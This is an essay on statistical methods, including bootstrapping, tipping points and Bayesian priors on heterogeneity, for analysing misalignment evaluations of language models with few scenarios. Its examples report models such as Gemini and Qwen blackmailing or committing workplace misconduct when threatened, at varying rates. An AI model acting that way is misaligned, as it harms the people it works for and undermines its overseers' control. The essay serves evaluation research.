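Bootstrapping is another way to avoid assuming a distribution. The analyst draws J scenarios at random from the J tested ones, allowing repeats, and averages their effects. After doing this thousands of times, the analyst uses the spread of the averages as the standard error.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the number of distinct resamples of J scenarios, ignoring order, as (2J-1)! / (J!·(J-1)!). For three scenarios there are only 10, so drawing 10,000 resamples just repeats the same ten. Three contain one scenario three times, six contain one scenario twice and another once, and one contains each scenario once.

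The bootstrap standard error is also too small, because resampling treats the tested scenarios as the whole population and so divides by J instead of J-1 when calculating the variance. It is √((J-1)/J) times the usual standard error, or 18% too small with three scenarios and 9% too small with six. The same article describes a British survey of welfare cheating with two people in each stratum, where the shortfall was 29%. Długosz and colleagues resampled whole maths questions, but with 100 of them the shortfall was only half a percent.

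A common bootstrap interval covers the middle 95% of the resampled averages. With three scenarios, a resample repeats the lowest effect three times with probability 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it always runs from the lowest effect to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three effects fall on the same side of that average. If the effects are distributed symmetrically and s is negligible, this happens in a quarter of studies, so the supposed 95% interval has 75% coverage.

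Bootstrapping tau is even less useful. One resample in nine draws the same scenario all three times, which makes S zero, and no resample contains a scenario more extreme than those tested. The article advises against bootstrapping the very smallest samples and suggests adding assumptions instead, such as a particular shape for the distribution, as the t interval does.

### The tau at which a conclusion fails

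All these methods either estimate tau or use the observed spread in its place. A tipping-point analysis instead finds how large tau would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Medical statisticians use the same idea for other unknowns. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) tests a finding that two ethnic groups respond similarly to a treatment by shifting the scores taken from one publication. Lowering the scores by 0.05 overturns the finding, but raising them by up to 0.20 doesn't.

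Bender and colleagues recommend something similar for tau: as a check on an analysis that assumes no differences between studies, the analyst can fix tau at several reasonable values. The multiplier is then 1.96, because the analyst isn't estimating tau. With equal errors, the interval for the average is m ± 1.96·√((tau² + s²)/J), and it reaches zero when

tau = √(J·m²/1.96² - s²)

For the four-effect example, J is 4, m is 1.2 and s is 0.2, so the tipping point is about 1.2.

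| Assumed tau | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| 0.42 (lower end of the interval for tau) | 0.74 to 1.66 |
| 0.80 (REML estimate) | 0.40 to 2.00 |
| 1.2 (tipping point) | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| 3.1 (upper end of the interval for tau) | -1.8 to 4.2 |

The tipping point is well inside the 95% interval for tau, which runs from 0.42 to 3.1. If tau were 1.2, 28% of four-scenario studies would have an S at or below the observed 0.82. The data therefore can't rule out values of tau that would make the average effect non-significant.

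The formula uses the average effect but not the spread, so the other four effects from the previous section (1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2) have the same tipping point. Their interval for tau is only 0 to 0.23. The conclusion that the average effect is positive would hold for any tau in that range, as long as the scenarios are an unselected sample.

The tipping point, the tau at which the interval reaches zero, differs between claims. A forecast that a fifth scenario will also show a positive effect has to allow for that scenario's own departure from the average. With tau fixed, the forecast's interval is m ± 1.96·√(tau² + (tau² + s²)/J), which reaches zero at a tau of 0.54. The REML estimate is 0.80, so even if that estimate is right, the interval includes zero and doesn't support the forecast.

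*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) finds the method most useful when the tipping point has a clear practical meaning. In one of its trials, the conclusion changed only if control patients who left early had a hazard ratio of about 0.68 relative to patients on the drug, and a doctor can judge whether that is plausible. A tau of 1.2 has a practical meaning too. If the average effect is also 1.2, the threat would reduce misbehaviour in about one scenario in six. Someone who has seen many threat experiments may know whether reversals are that common, but we can't tell from the four effects, which are all positive.

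## Partial pooling and the prior on heterogeneity

Four effects can't show how common reversals are, but an analyst may know something about that from earlier experiments. A Bayesian hierarchical model can use this knowledge by adding a prior to the two-level model. The prior is a probability distribution for tau that the analyst sets before seeing the results. Combining it with the results gives the posterior, an updated distribution. REML gives a single estimate of tau, while a Bayesian analysis uses every possible value, weighted by its posterior probability.

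### Averaging over tau

The results enter through the likelihood, which measures how well each value of tau explains them. If every scenario has the same s and the analyst assumes nothing about the average effect beforehand, the likelihood is

L(tau) = (tau² + s²)^(-(J-1)/2) · exp(-(J-1)·S² / (2·(tau² + s²)))

For the four effects of 1.6, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.1, each with an s of 0.2, this becomes

L(tau) = (tau² + 0.04)^(-3/2) · exp(-1.01 / (tau² + 0.04))

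In a spreadsheet, the analyst can lay out a grid of a few hundred values of tau, multiply the likelihood by the prior at each one, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For scenarios with unequal errors, *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017) describes free software that does the same job and makes it quick to try several priors.

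If tau were known, the average effect would have a normal posterior with mean m and variance (tau² + s²)/J. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, point out that the classical and Bayesian answers agree in that case and differ only when tau is unknown. The Bayesian answer is then a mixture of these normal distributions, one for each value of tau on the grid, weighted by that value's posterior probability. The forecast for a new scenario is the same mixture with an extra tau² in each variance.

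### Pooling barely moves a scenario with many rollouts

Hierarchical models are best known for partial pooling, which pulls each scenario's estimate toward the overall average. For a given tau, the estimate of scenario j's true effect is

B·m + (1-B)·d_j, with B = s² / (s² + tau²)

The shrinkage weight B is the share of the estimate that comes from the average. When s is 0.2 and tau is 0.8, B is about 6%, which moves the lowest of the four effects from 0.10 to 0.16 and the highest from 2.00 to 1.95. For Gemini's rates, where s is about 0.06 and tau is about 1.8, B is 0.1%.

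Pooling changes the estimate more for scenarios with little information. If the fourth scenario had an s of 0.8, B would be 50%. Qwen's blackmail result, zero out of 100 rollouts, has an s of about 1.4 in log-odds. With a tau of 2.5, B is about 24%, which raises the estimated rate from 0.5% to roughly 1%. B is also large when tau is small, but then the scenarios agree, so pooling changes their estimates little.

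Fitting a hierarchical model to thousands of rollouts therefore barely changes the scenario estimates, whatever the prior. The prior still affects the average over scenarios and forecasts for new ones, because both depend directly on tau.

### Why the data never exclude a tau of zero

Several obvious priors fail for an analyst who has no particular knowledge and wants to favour no value over any other. Gelman (2006) explains why in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, and the reasons can be seen in the likelihood.

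The likelihood is small but positive at a tau of zero, because rollout error alone can make scenario estimates differ. No set of results can therefore completely rule out identical true effects. For the four effects, the likelihood at zero is about three billionths of its maximum.

A uniform prior on the logarithm of tau, a natural choice for a quantity that has to be positive, gives equal weight to the ranges 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, 0.001 to 0.01, and so on without end. Its total weight near zero is therefore infinite. Even if the data multiply that weight by three billionths, it remains infinite, so the posterior collapses onto zero however much the scenarios differ. This posterior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite and can't be scaled to add up to 1.

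A uniform prior on tau has no such problem near zero, but it can have one for large tau, where the likelihood with J groups falls like 1/tau^(J-1). The area under this curve is infinite with two groups but finite with three, so a uniform prior on tau needs at least three groups. A uniform prior on tau² needs at least four. With one or two groups, the uniform prior on tau in effect leads to an infinite estimate of tau and no pooling. Gelman finds some sense in this, since two groups provide so little information about tau, but also finds it awkward that the result is fixed before anyone sees the data.

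With three groups, the uniform prior gives a proper posterior, but not a useful one. When s is negligible, the resulting interval for the average is a t interval with J-2 degrees of freedom instead of J-1, and its standard error is larger by a factor of √((J-1)/(J-2)). The table gives interval half-widths in standard errors (S/√J) and how often the Bayesian interval contains the true value.

| Scenarios (J) | Ordinary t interval | Uniform prior on tau | Coverage with the uniform prior |
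|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 18.0 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 5.27 | 98.7% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.67 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.10 | 97.3% |

With three scenarios, the supposedly neutral prior makes the interval four times as wide as one with exact coverage. Gelman describes the same tendency more generally, explaining that a uniform prior overestimates tau on average because tau can't be negative, so estimates can fall further above the true value than below it.

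### Inverse-gamma priors and the eight schools

For years the usual prior was an inverse-gamma distribution on tau², with density proportional to

(tau²)^-(a+1) · exp(-b/tau²)

Analysts typically set a and b to 0.001 to make the inverse-gamma(a, b) prior on the variance uninformative. The inverse-gamma family is popular because it keeps the formulas simple for Gibbs sampling, an older method of simulating posteriors. The examples distributed with BUGS, a widely used program, also used 0.001.

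Gelman's test case is a set of eight experiments, one per school, on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test. Scores run from 200 to 800, and Gelman considers 100 points a realistic upper limit for the standard deviation of the coaching effect between schools. With a uniform prior, the posterior supports standard deviations from zero to about 20 points, with a thin tail above. With a and b equal to 1, the prior concentrates between 0.5 and 5 points. The likelihood is nearly flat over that range, so the posterior reproduces the prior. With both equal to 0.001, the prior has an even sharper peak near zero and distorts the result further. An analyst using either of these last two priors would conclude that schools differ little and would pull the schools' estimates strongly together, even though the data contain little information about how much the schools differ.

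*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2021) explains why the family seems more suitable than it is. It is the natural prior for the variance of directly observed numbers, where two unequal values prove that the variance is positive. In a hierarchical model, one observes only estimates of the true effects, and two unequal estimates are compatible with a tau of zero.

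Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, add that an inverse-gamma prior biases the posterior away from a tau of zero, because the prior density is exactly zero there and the likelihood is not. This point and Gelman's seemingly opposite complaint are both right. With a and b at 0.001, the prior density for tau peaks at 0.045, so the prior rules out zero but pulls tau toward values just above it.

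How much harm this does depends on the results. For the four effects that clearly differ, the version with 0.001 gives almost the same interval for the average as the t test. A sensible prior matters most when the scenarios agree closely, as the other four effects from the earlier example do (1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2). For these, the posterior median of tau is 0.09 with a and b at 0.001. With both at 1, it is 0.70, more than three times the range of the observed effects. With both at 0.000001, it is about 0.015. Reducing a and b further does not approach a proper posterior, because the limiting prior is uniform on the logarithm of tau and its posterior is improper.

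Despite the criticism, *A Bayesian hierarchical model for meta-analysis* (2026) still uses 0.001 for both values in a simulation of nine studies.

### Half-Cauchy, half-t and half-normal

Gelman proposes working with tau rather than tau², and with the half-t family:

p(tau) ∝ (1 + (tau/A)²/ν)^(-(ν+1)/2)

The half-t prior is the positive half of a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale A. It is nearly flat close to zero and then declines. With ν equal to 1 it is a half-Cauchy, which has a very long tail. As ν grows it approaches a half-normal, which has a short tail. As A grows it approaches the uniform prior.

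Gelman illustrated such a prior by re-analysing the coaching data using only the first three schools. Under the uniform prior, the posterior for tau had an extremely long right tail, with substantial probability on implausibly high values. Gelman then used a half-Cauchy with a scale of 25 points, slightly more than the expected standard deviation. The posterior followed the likelihood at the low end but lost most of the unrealistic upper tail. Gelman calls such a prior weakly informative, meaning that it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. The example supports starting with a uniform prior on tau and switching to the half-t family when there are fewer than about five groups.

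Choosing a prior within the family is mostly a matter of choosing how long its tail is. Röver and colleagues compare priors that all have a median of 1. The half-normal puts 95% of its probability below 2.9, a half-t with four degrees of freedom below 3.75, and the half-Cauchy below 12.7. If the analyst has set the scale too low, a long tail means strong data can still pull the posterior upward. But it also weakens the protection against absurd values, which was the reason for having a prior.

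Polson and Scott recommend the half-Cauchy as a general default, partly because its estimates have low average error by non-Bayesian standards. But their error calculations use 7 and 15 groups, where the prior's tail matters less. Gelman has since moved toward priors with shorter tails. A 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters*, favours a half-normal with scale 1.

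### Choosing a scale

The meaning of "scale 1" depends on the units. In log-odds, a tau of 0.5 implies that the effects in two randomly chosen scenarios typically differ by a factor of 1.6 in the odds. The factor is 2.6 for a tau of 1 and 6.7 for a tau of 2. Röver and colleagues suggest choosing the prior according to which of these differences is believable. They repeat an older classification for medical treatments, in which a tau between 0.1 and 0.5 is reasonable, one between 0.5 and 1 is fairly high, and one above 1 is fairly extreme.

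For effects measured as log odds ratios, they arrive at a half-normal with scale 0.5, which has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.98. For the log-odds of a rate, they use scale 1 in their example, which concerns how many patients on placebo recover. Researchers design trials to measure a treatment's effect well, not to make recovery rates comparable.

As an extreme case for rates, they consider a world in which every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The standard deviation of the log-odds would then be 1.81. Gemini's six scenarios have an S of 1.79. A spread that would be extreme in medicine is ordinary for a language model in scenarios that range from marking an email as spam to blackmail, so an analyst should not adopt medical scales without considering whether they fit.

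A half-normal prior with scale 1 lowers the estimate of Gemini's tau somewhat. The posterior median is 1.6 and the 95% interval runs from 1.05 to 2.6, whereas the chi-square interval reached 4.4. The forecast for a new scenario still runs from about 1% to 95%. The prior removed the most extreme values of tau, but they were not the main reason the forecast was useless.

An eye researcher with five clinical studies had seen prior scales of 0.5 and 1 in use and asked Gelman why not 0.1 or 0.2. In a 2020 post, *You don't need a retina specialist*, Gelman replies that it depends on how large the effects could be, and that 0.1 or 0.2 will often be fine where nobody expects large ones. Those scales would be too small for a threat that multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by three in one scenario and by seven in another.

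### The four effects under five priors

The next table shows the results of the grid calculation for the effects 1.6, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.1. The last two columns give the posterior probabilities that the average effect is negative and that a fifth scenario's true effect is negative.

| Prior | Median of tau | 95% interval for tau | 95% interval for the average | Average negative | Fifth effect negative |
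|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on tau | 1.2 | 0.48 to 6.3 | -0.9 to 3.3 | 7% | 19% |
| Inverse-gamma, 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.41 to 3.0 | -0.1 to 2.5 | 3% | 13% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.87 | 0.43 to 1.9 | 0.15 to 2.25 | 1.6% | 12% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 2.2 | 0.15 to 2.25 | 1.7% | 11% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.3% | 7% |

The lower ends of the intervals for tau hardly differ, but the upper ends differ by a factor of five. Four clearly different effects rule out a small tau under any of these priors, but they provide little evidence against a large one, so the prior largely determines the upper end.

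The half-normal prior with scale 1 shows this most plainly. Data from the four scenarios reduce the probability that tau is below 0.42 from 33% to 2%. But they barely change the probability that matters for the conclusion, which is that tau is above 1.2, the point at which the average stops being significant. That probability is 23% before the data and 21% after.

With a prior scale of 0.5, the interval for the average is nearly the same as if the REML estimate of 0.80 were treated as known. A prior this tight removes nearly all the extra width that comes from having only four scenarios. This is a great benefit if effects in this field really do vary so little, but otherwise the narrower interval is unjustified.

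### Penalised likelihood

Some analysts want to avoid estimates of zero without adopting the rest of the Bayesian approach. Chung and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2013, which Friede and colleagues describe as a hybrid. It multiplies the likelihood by a gamma distribution that is zero at a tau of zero, takes the value of tau at which the product is highest, and then continues as in a classical analysis. In one simple version, the multiplier is just tau, so the analyst maximises

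log L(tau) + log(tau)

The logarithm of tau goes to minus infinity as tau approaches zero, so the maximum can't be at zero. The logarithm changes slowly elsewhere, so the estimate can still be very small if the data support a small value.

For the four similar effects (1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2), REML gives zero and this method gives 0.15. The interval for the average, using a multiplier of 1.96, widens from 1.00–1.40 to 0.95–1.45. A full Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives 0.85–1.55. The penalty keeps the estimate above zero, but the interval still leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate. For the original four effects, the penalty raises the estimate from 0.80 to 1.0.

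The half-t priors have their highest density at zero, and so does the posterior for the similar effects. An analyst who reported the peak of the posterior would therefore get an estimate of zero again. Averaging over the whole posterior avoids this, which is why Gelman used to see zero-avoiding priors as a tool only for point estimates. The 2018 post raises the possibility of excluding zero in a full Bayesian analysis too, but to speed up computation, because simulations can be slow when much of the posterior lies near zero. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), which studies the effects of genetic variants measured in only a few studies, uses a prior with finite total weight to keep the variance from collapsing to zero.

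### Coverage in simulations

If the true taus of many studies follow the prior, 95% Bayesian intervals will contain the true average in 95% of those studies on average, as Röver and colleagues explain. This coverage isn't guaranteed at every value of tau. It will usually be too high where tau is small compared with the prior and too low where tau is large.

In simulations from *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gave close to 95% coverage when the true tau was 0.4, higher coverage when tau was smaller, and lower coverage when it was larger.

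Friede and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 3, 5 and 10 studies, with tau ranging from 0 to 1.4 and 10,000 repetitions per setting. They compared half-normal priors with scales 0.5 and 1 against a uniform prior from 0 to 4 and several classical methods. Intervals based on the normal quantile 1.96 had coverage well below 95% in many settings. Bayesian intervals with half-normal priors often had coverage above 95%, as did modified Hartung-Knapp intervals, which tended to be longer than the Bayesian ones. All the methods estimated the average about equally accurately, so the choice of prior mainly affected the reported uncertainty.

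Seide and colleagues used the same two half-normal priors in their simulations of yes/no outcomes in 2 to 10 studies. The Bayesian intervals had better coverage than the 1.96 intervals, except in some cases of very large tau, and were considerably narrower than the adjusted classical ones. The narrower intervals are an improvement only if the prior fits. Gemini's rates would have a very large tau by medical standards, so the coverage advantage may not hold for them.

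Williams, Rast and Bürkner (2018), in *Bayesian Meta-Analysis with Weakly Informative Prior Distributions*, ran the comparison for psychology, with 3 to 40 studies and tau up to 0.6 on a scale where typical effects are about 0.4. With three or five studies, classical false positive rates approached 20%, while Bayesian rates were far lower. When tau was zero, the Bayesian intervals almost always contained the true average. As they had expected, a half-t prior with a short tail and a scale of 0.2 produced more false positives than the other priors when tau was large.

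The comparison favored the Bayesian methods because the classical intervals all used a multiplier of 1.96. Using the t multiplier instead would have removed much of the excess false positives without a prior. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence against using 1.96 than for using Bayesian methods.

Seven studies tested whether telling hotel guests about other guests' habits gets them to reuse towels. REML estimated tau, the between-study standard deviation, as zero and gave an interval from 0.04 to 0.21 for the average effect. With a half-Cauchy prior on tau, the interval widened to -0.05 to 0.22, which includes zero.

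Results are worse for tau itself. In *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021) simulated data like those from the eight schools, with a true tau of 0.4 points, far smaller than the error in each school's estimate. Under an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1, none of the 100 intervals contained the true value. Under a half-t prior with four degrees of freedom and scale 1, every interval did, but the estimate was still about 0.6 too high on average. When s is much larger than tau, the prior mostly determines the estimate of tau.

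*Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) tested 11 priors meant to be uninformative and found that none gave prediction intervals with accurate coverage for a new study's effect when there were fewer than 10 studies. Misalignment studies with three to six scenarios fall in this range, although running more rollouts per scenario than a medical trial has patients would remove part of the problem.

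A prior on tau also cannot make up for a shortage of events. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* simulated two, four or six small trials and found that all the priors led to an overestimate of the average effect when only 5% of control patients had an event. A scenario in which a model misbehaves once in 100 rollouts also has too few events, and the remedy is to run more rollouts.

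### Does the prior decide the result?

Sceptics can point to the table of five priors, where the same four effects give a negative average a probability of 7% or 0.3%, depending on the prior the analyst chose. A reader who doesn't share that prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Röver and colleagues don't dispute this dependence. One of their examples combines two trials of a drug against organ rejection after liver transplants in children. The log odds ratios are -2.31 and -1.26, with standard errors of about 0.6, and the two results are compatible with anything from identical effects to a tau of 10 or 20. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the posterior for tau looks almost the same as the prior, and the interval for the average effect runs from -2.9 to -0.7, compared with about -8.5 to 4.9 for the Hartung-Knapp interval. Nearly all the difference comes from the prior, but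 the Hartung-Knapp interval includes the clinically implausible possibility that the drug multiplies the odds of rejection by more than 100. In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016), Friede, Röver and colleagues found that such long and inconclusive intervals are the general rule for two studies.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that every other method also makes an implicit assumption about tau. A common-effect analysis sets tau to zero, which is a far stronger assumption than any prior in the table. In the four-effect example, REML with a multiplier of 1.96 assumes that tau is exactly 0.80 and gives a 0.2% probability that the average is negative.

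The reply works less well against the t interval. A uniform prior on the logarithm of √(tau² + s²) reproduces that interval and gives a 3% probability of a negative average. Taken literally, this prior makes a tau between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 1 and 10, which nobody believes about the effect of a threat. But the t interval's coverage doesn't depend on that prior. With equal errors and normally distributed effects, the coverage is 95% whatever tau is, and no Bayesian interval that is narrower on average for plausible values of tau can guarantee the same coverage for all other values.

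The t interval can still be too short when scenarios agree by chance. For the four similar effects, it runs from 1.07 to 1.33, while the Bayesian interval, which also allows for rollout error, runs from 0.85 to 1.55. An analyst who knows s precisely, as misalignment researchers do, discards information by using S alone.

Results from the two approaches can go in the same table. Röver and colleagues note that if one prior puts more weight on larger values of tau than another throughout its range, so does its posterior. An analyst can therefore bracket the answer with a tight prior and a loose one. In the four-effect example, the results support a positive average under half-normal priors with scales 0.5 and 1, but not under the uniform prior. Concluding that the average is positive therefore requires some reason to doubt very large values of tau, but not a precise opinion about tau.

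Bracketing doesn't help if the analyst chose the priors after seeing which ones gave a significant result. With so few scenarios, that choice can matter as much as dropping a scenario, and it is harder to notice. Röver and colleagues hope that agreed priors for common kinds of outcome will make it easier to specify a prior in advance and avoid suspicion that it was adjusted later. A misalignment team can write down its prior, and why it chose that scale, before the first rollout.

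## Where an informative prior can come from

A team that wants to write down its prior before the first rollout needs some basis for the scale. Medical researchers take it from past studies. The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews contains thousands of meta-analyses, each with its own tau for how much the true effects varied. An analyst can use the distribution of those tau values as the prior for the next meta-analysis.

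### Learning the distribution of tau

The simplest approach is to estimate tau in each past meta-analysis and fit a distribution to the estimates. Bartoš, Gronau and colleagues (2021) did this in *Bayesian model-averaged meta-analysis in medicine*, using half of Cochrane's meta-analyses of continuous outcomes. They left out any with fewer than ten studies, because the estimates would be unreliable. Most meta-analyses are far smaller than that, and only 423 of 3,092 remained after this exclusion and a check for missing data. One of the fitted distributions is a half-normal with scale 0.57 in standardized mean differences, or about 1.0 in log-odds by the usual conversion.

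They also excluded 68 estimates below 0.01, because their method assigns a separate probability to a tau of exactly zero. The half-normal therefore describes tau only in meta-analyses that have some heterogeneity. Using it without the separate probability for zero gives a prior that is biased toward high values of tau.

Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, avoid estimating each tau. They generalize an approach that Turner and colleagues had used in 2015 for yes/no outcomes in the Cochrane database. If y_ij is the result of study i in past meta-analysis j, and s_ij is its standard error, the model is

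y_ij ~ Normal(mu_j, s_ij² + tau_j²)

tau_j ~ half-normal with scale A

A ~ uniform between 0 and 10

The first line is the two-level model, applied to each past meta-analysis. The second treats the taus as draws from a distribution, and the third assumes almost nothing about that distribution's scale. A tiny meta-analysis whose estimate of tau would be zero contributes its likelihood instead of that estimate. The likelihood is compatible with a wide range of taus, so it has little influence on A. The software then simulates the tau of a future meta-analysis many times, and the distribution of those values is the new prior.

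Their example uses 40 meta-analyses, comprising 131 studies, from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. The resulting prior for a log odds ratio is close to a half-normal with scale 0.22. Its median is 0.14 and 95% of it lies below 0.46. The 40 separate estimates would have been a poor substitute because at least half were zero and one outlier accounted for much of their average of 0.21.

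Forty meta-analyses is a small collection, but using fewer would have made the prior much less informative. The scale rises to 0.31 with only the 20 most recent meta-analyses, to 0.56 with ten and to 0.82 with five. The priors from ten and five are wider than the half-normal with scale 0.5 that analysts commonly use without any past data.

A prior built from a few past datasets is wide even if those datasets are large enough to give their taus exactly. If the taus of N past datasets have a root mean square of 0.5, the prior for the next tau under this model is a half-t with N-1 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5·√(N/(N-1)). Its 95% point is 2.6 with three past datasets, 1.6 with five and 1.07 with twenty. Estimating the distribution of tau from three datasets is about as imprecise as estimating tau from three scenarios. A single huge benchmark doesn't solve this, because it supplies only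 one tau however many scenarios it has.

Röver and colleagues then applied their prior to the next suitable IQWiG report, which combined two trials of a lung implant for emphysema. The log odds ratios for death in the two trials were 0.31 and 0.25.

| Method | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|
| Prior from the 40 past meta-analyses | -0.61 to 1.14 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | -0.78 to 1.32 |
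| Hartung-Knapp | -0.07 to 0.60 |
| Modified Hartung-Knapp | -5.0 to 5.5 |

The posterior for tau was almost identical to the prior, so nearly everything the analysis assumed about tau came from the other 40 reports. The shape of the prior mattered little. Priors derived from the same 40 reports by assuming exponential, log-normal or half-Cauchy distributions gave very similar intervals. Bartoš and colleagues also found little difference between their candidate shapes when they tested them on the other half of the Cochrane data. Most of the effort should therefore go into choosing the prior's scale.

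### Whether medical priors transfer

Informative priors don't transfer freely even within medicine. Turner and colleagues found that results varied least between studies when the outcome was death. Many of the 40 IQWiG analyses concerned deaths, so Röver and colleagues warn against treating their example as a general recommendation. Bartoš and colleagues propose separate priors for 46 medical subfields.

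The default scale of 0.5 seems far too small for language models at first. Gemini's rates across six scenarios have a spread (tau) of 1.79, and this prior gives a probability of only 0.03% to a tau at least that large. It gives only 3% to a tau above 1.1, the lower end of the interval for Gemini's tau.

But the default is for treatment effects, and 1.79 is the spread of baseline rates across scenarios. A causal finding, such as "threats make models misbehave", needs a prior for how much the *effect* varies across scenarios. The effect may vary much less than the baseline rates do, because each scenario's baseline cancels when its results with and without the threat are compared.

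I would expect that to be true, but the evidence is thin, because evaluations seldom report the spread of effects.

Anthropic's direct instructions lowered the log-odds in Claude Opus 4 by 3.7 in one scenario and 2.1 in the other. These two drops have a standard deviation of 1.1, but with only two scenarios, tau could be much larger.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has far more data: 60,112 yes/no safety outcomes from models running under different scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and manages its prompts. The variation in a scaffold's effect between benchmarks accounts for 3.2 times as much variance as its average effect. In a simple comparison of two scaffolds, this would make tau about 1.8 times the average effect, and the effect would have the opposite sign to the average in roughly 29% of benchmarks. The ratio is high partly because the average effect was tiny, and whole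 benchmarks may differ more than scenarios do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that effects are stable just because baselines cancel.

### Spreads reported by larger AI evaluations

Spreads of rates are easier to find. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether chatbots comfort people instead of helping them, using 130 "trap" scenarios such as a 52-year-old accountant who wants to become a neurosurgeon. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 387 kinds of task in 15 simulated phone apps. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone calls to customer-service agents in 213 scenarios. The last column of the table converts their figures to log-odds, assuming a normal distribution and an average rate of about 40% for the app tasks and 50% for the calls.

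| Evaluation | What varies between scenarios | Reported spread | Approximate tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel and Laban | Chance of comfort in place of help, across 18 models | 1.31 in log-odds | 1.3 |
| D'Oro and colleagues | Chance of completing a task, within one app | 0.25 in probability, from a raw 0.39 | 1.4, or 3.5 from the raw figure |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Scores of one voice agent | 0% to 47% of total variance | 0 to 2.5 for a yes/no score |

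The figure of 1.31 is probably too low for any single model. Each model answered each scenario once, so the estimate covers only the difficulty that all 18 models share and leaves out differences in which scenarios each model finds hard. The analysis also distinguishes models only by capability tier, although GPT-4o failed 17% of the traps and the other six models in its tier failed under 1%. Ignoring such differences makes a logistic model underestimate the spread between scenarios.

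Knowing about the scenarios in advance didn't help much either. Ariel and Laban graded every scenario's difficulty before testing any model. Failure rates rose from 5.9% in the obvious traps to 12.7% in the subtle ones, a difference of 0.8 in log-odds. With a tau of 1.31, two scenarios picked at random would differ by about 1.5 in log-odds on average.

D'Oro and colleagues seem to have overcorrected the phone-task figure when they reduced it from 0.39 to 0.25 to remove rollout noise. Each scenario's rate averages about 57 outcomes, so the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.07, and subtracting its variance leaves 0.38. They themselves describe the raw value as only slightly inflated. The 0.38 figure seems more credible, and it implies a much larger tau, with many tasks that agents nearly always complete and many that they nearly always fail. Changing an app's data or appearance within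 a scenario mattered far less, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.05.

The voice-agent study reports the share of variance that lies between scenarios, which is the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. This share depends on the metric as well as the scenarios. For a yes/no score averaging 50%, a share of 10% corresponds to a tau of 0.7 and a share of 47% to a tau of 2.5. Variation between repeated calls exceeded variation between scenarios throughout the study, so individual runs can be very noisy even when tau is large.

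Gemini's 1.79 looks ordinary next to these figures. A half-normal prior with scale 2, which has a median of 1.35, would be reasonable for rates. However, none of the three evaluations measures sabotage or blackmail, and two mostly measure competence.

### Two suites that measure misbehaviour

AM-Bench, the grid of 35 workplace scenarios, comes closer to providing an informative prior. For one model, 35 scenarios would narrow the interval for tau to between 0.81 and 1.31 times S. But the main results are averages, and tau can't be estimated from an average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.1% could mean that it misbehaves about 62% of the time in every scenario, or that it always misbehaves in about 22 scenarios and never in the other 13.

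The averages for each type of threat allow a crude guess at tau. Gemini's highest average was 84.6%, so its five averages must have a standard deviation of at least 12.6 points. Each average covers seven scenarios, so if the type of threat made no difference, single scenarios would have to vary √7 times as much, by about 33 points, which is a tau of roughly 2.4. The type of threat probably does make a difference, so tau could be much lower. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper breaks the rates down by scenario, which makes it a better starting point for an analyst.

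The ablations are the more valuable part of AM-Bench. Zhang and colleagues ran every scenario again without the threat, without the opportunity for misconduct, and without either, with 25 responses each time. Removing the threat lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 62.1% to 34.5%. Comparing each scenario with and without the threat would give 35 estimates of the threat's effect, which is the kind of data needed to set a prior for a causal finding.

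With 25 responses per condition, each effect would have an error of about 0.6 in log-odds. If the true tau for effects were 0.5, a typical interval would run from 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 responses per condition, it would run from 0.37 to 0.70, which is useful, but only for models that misbehave often enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.2%, would contribute almost nothing. The other models would not count as separate past datasets, because all ten faced the same scenarios. They may also react differently. For GPT-5.4 mini, removing the threat *raised* the average from 14.3% to 18.1%.

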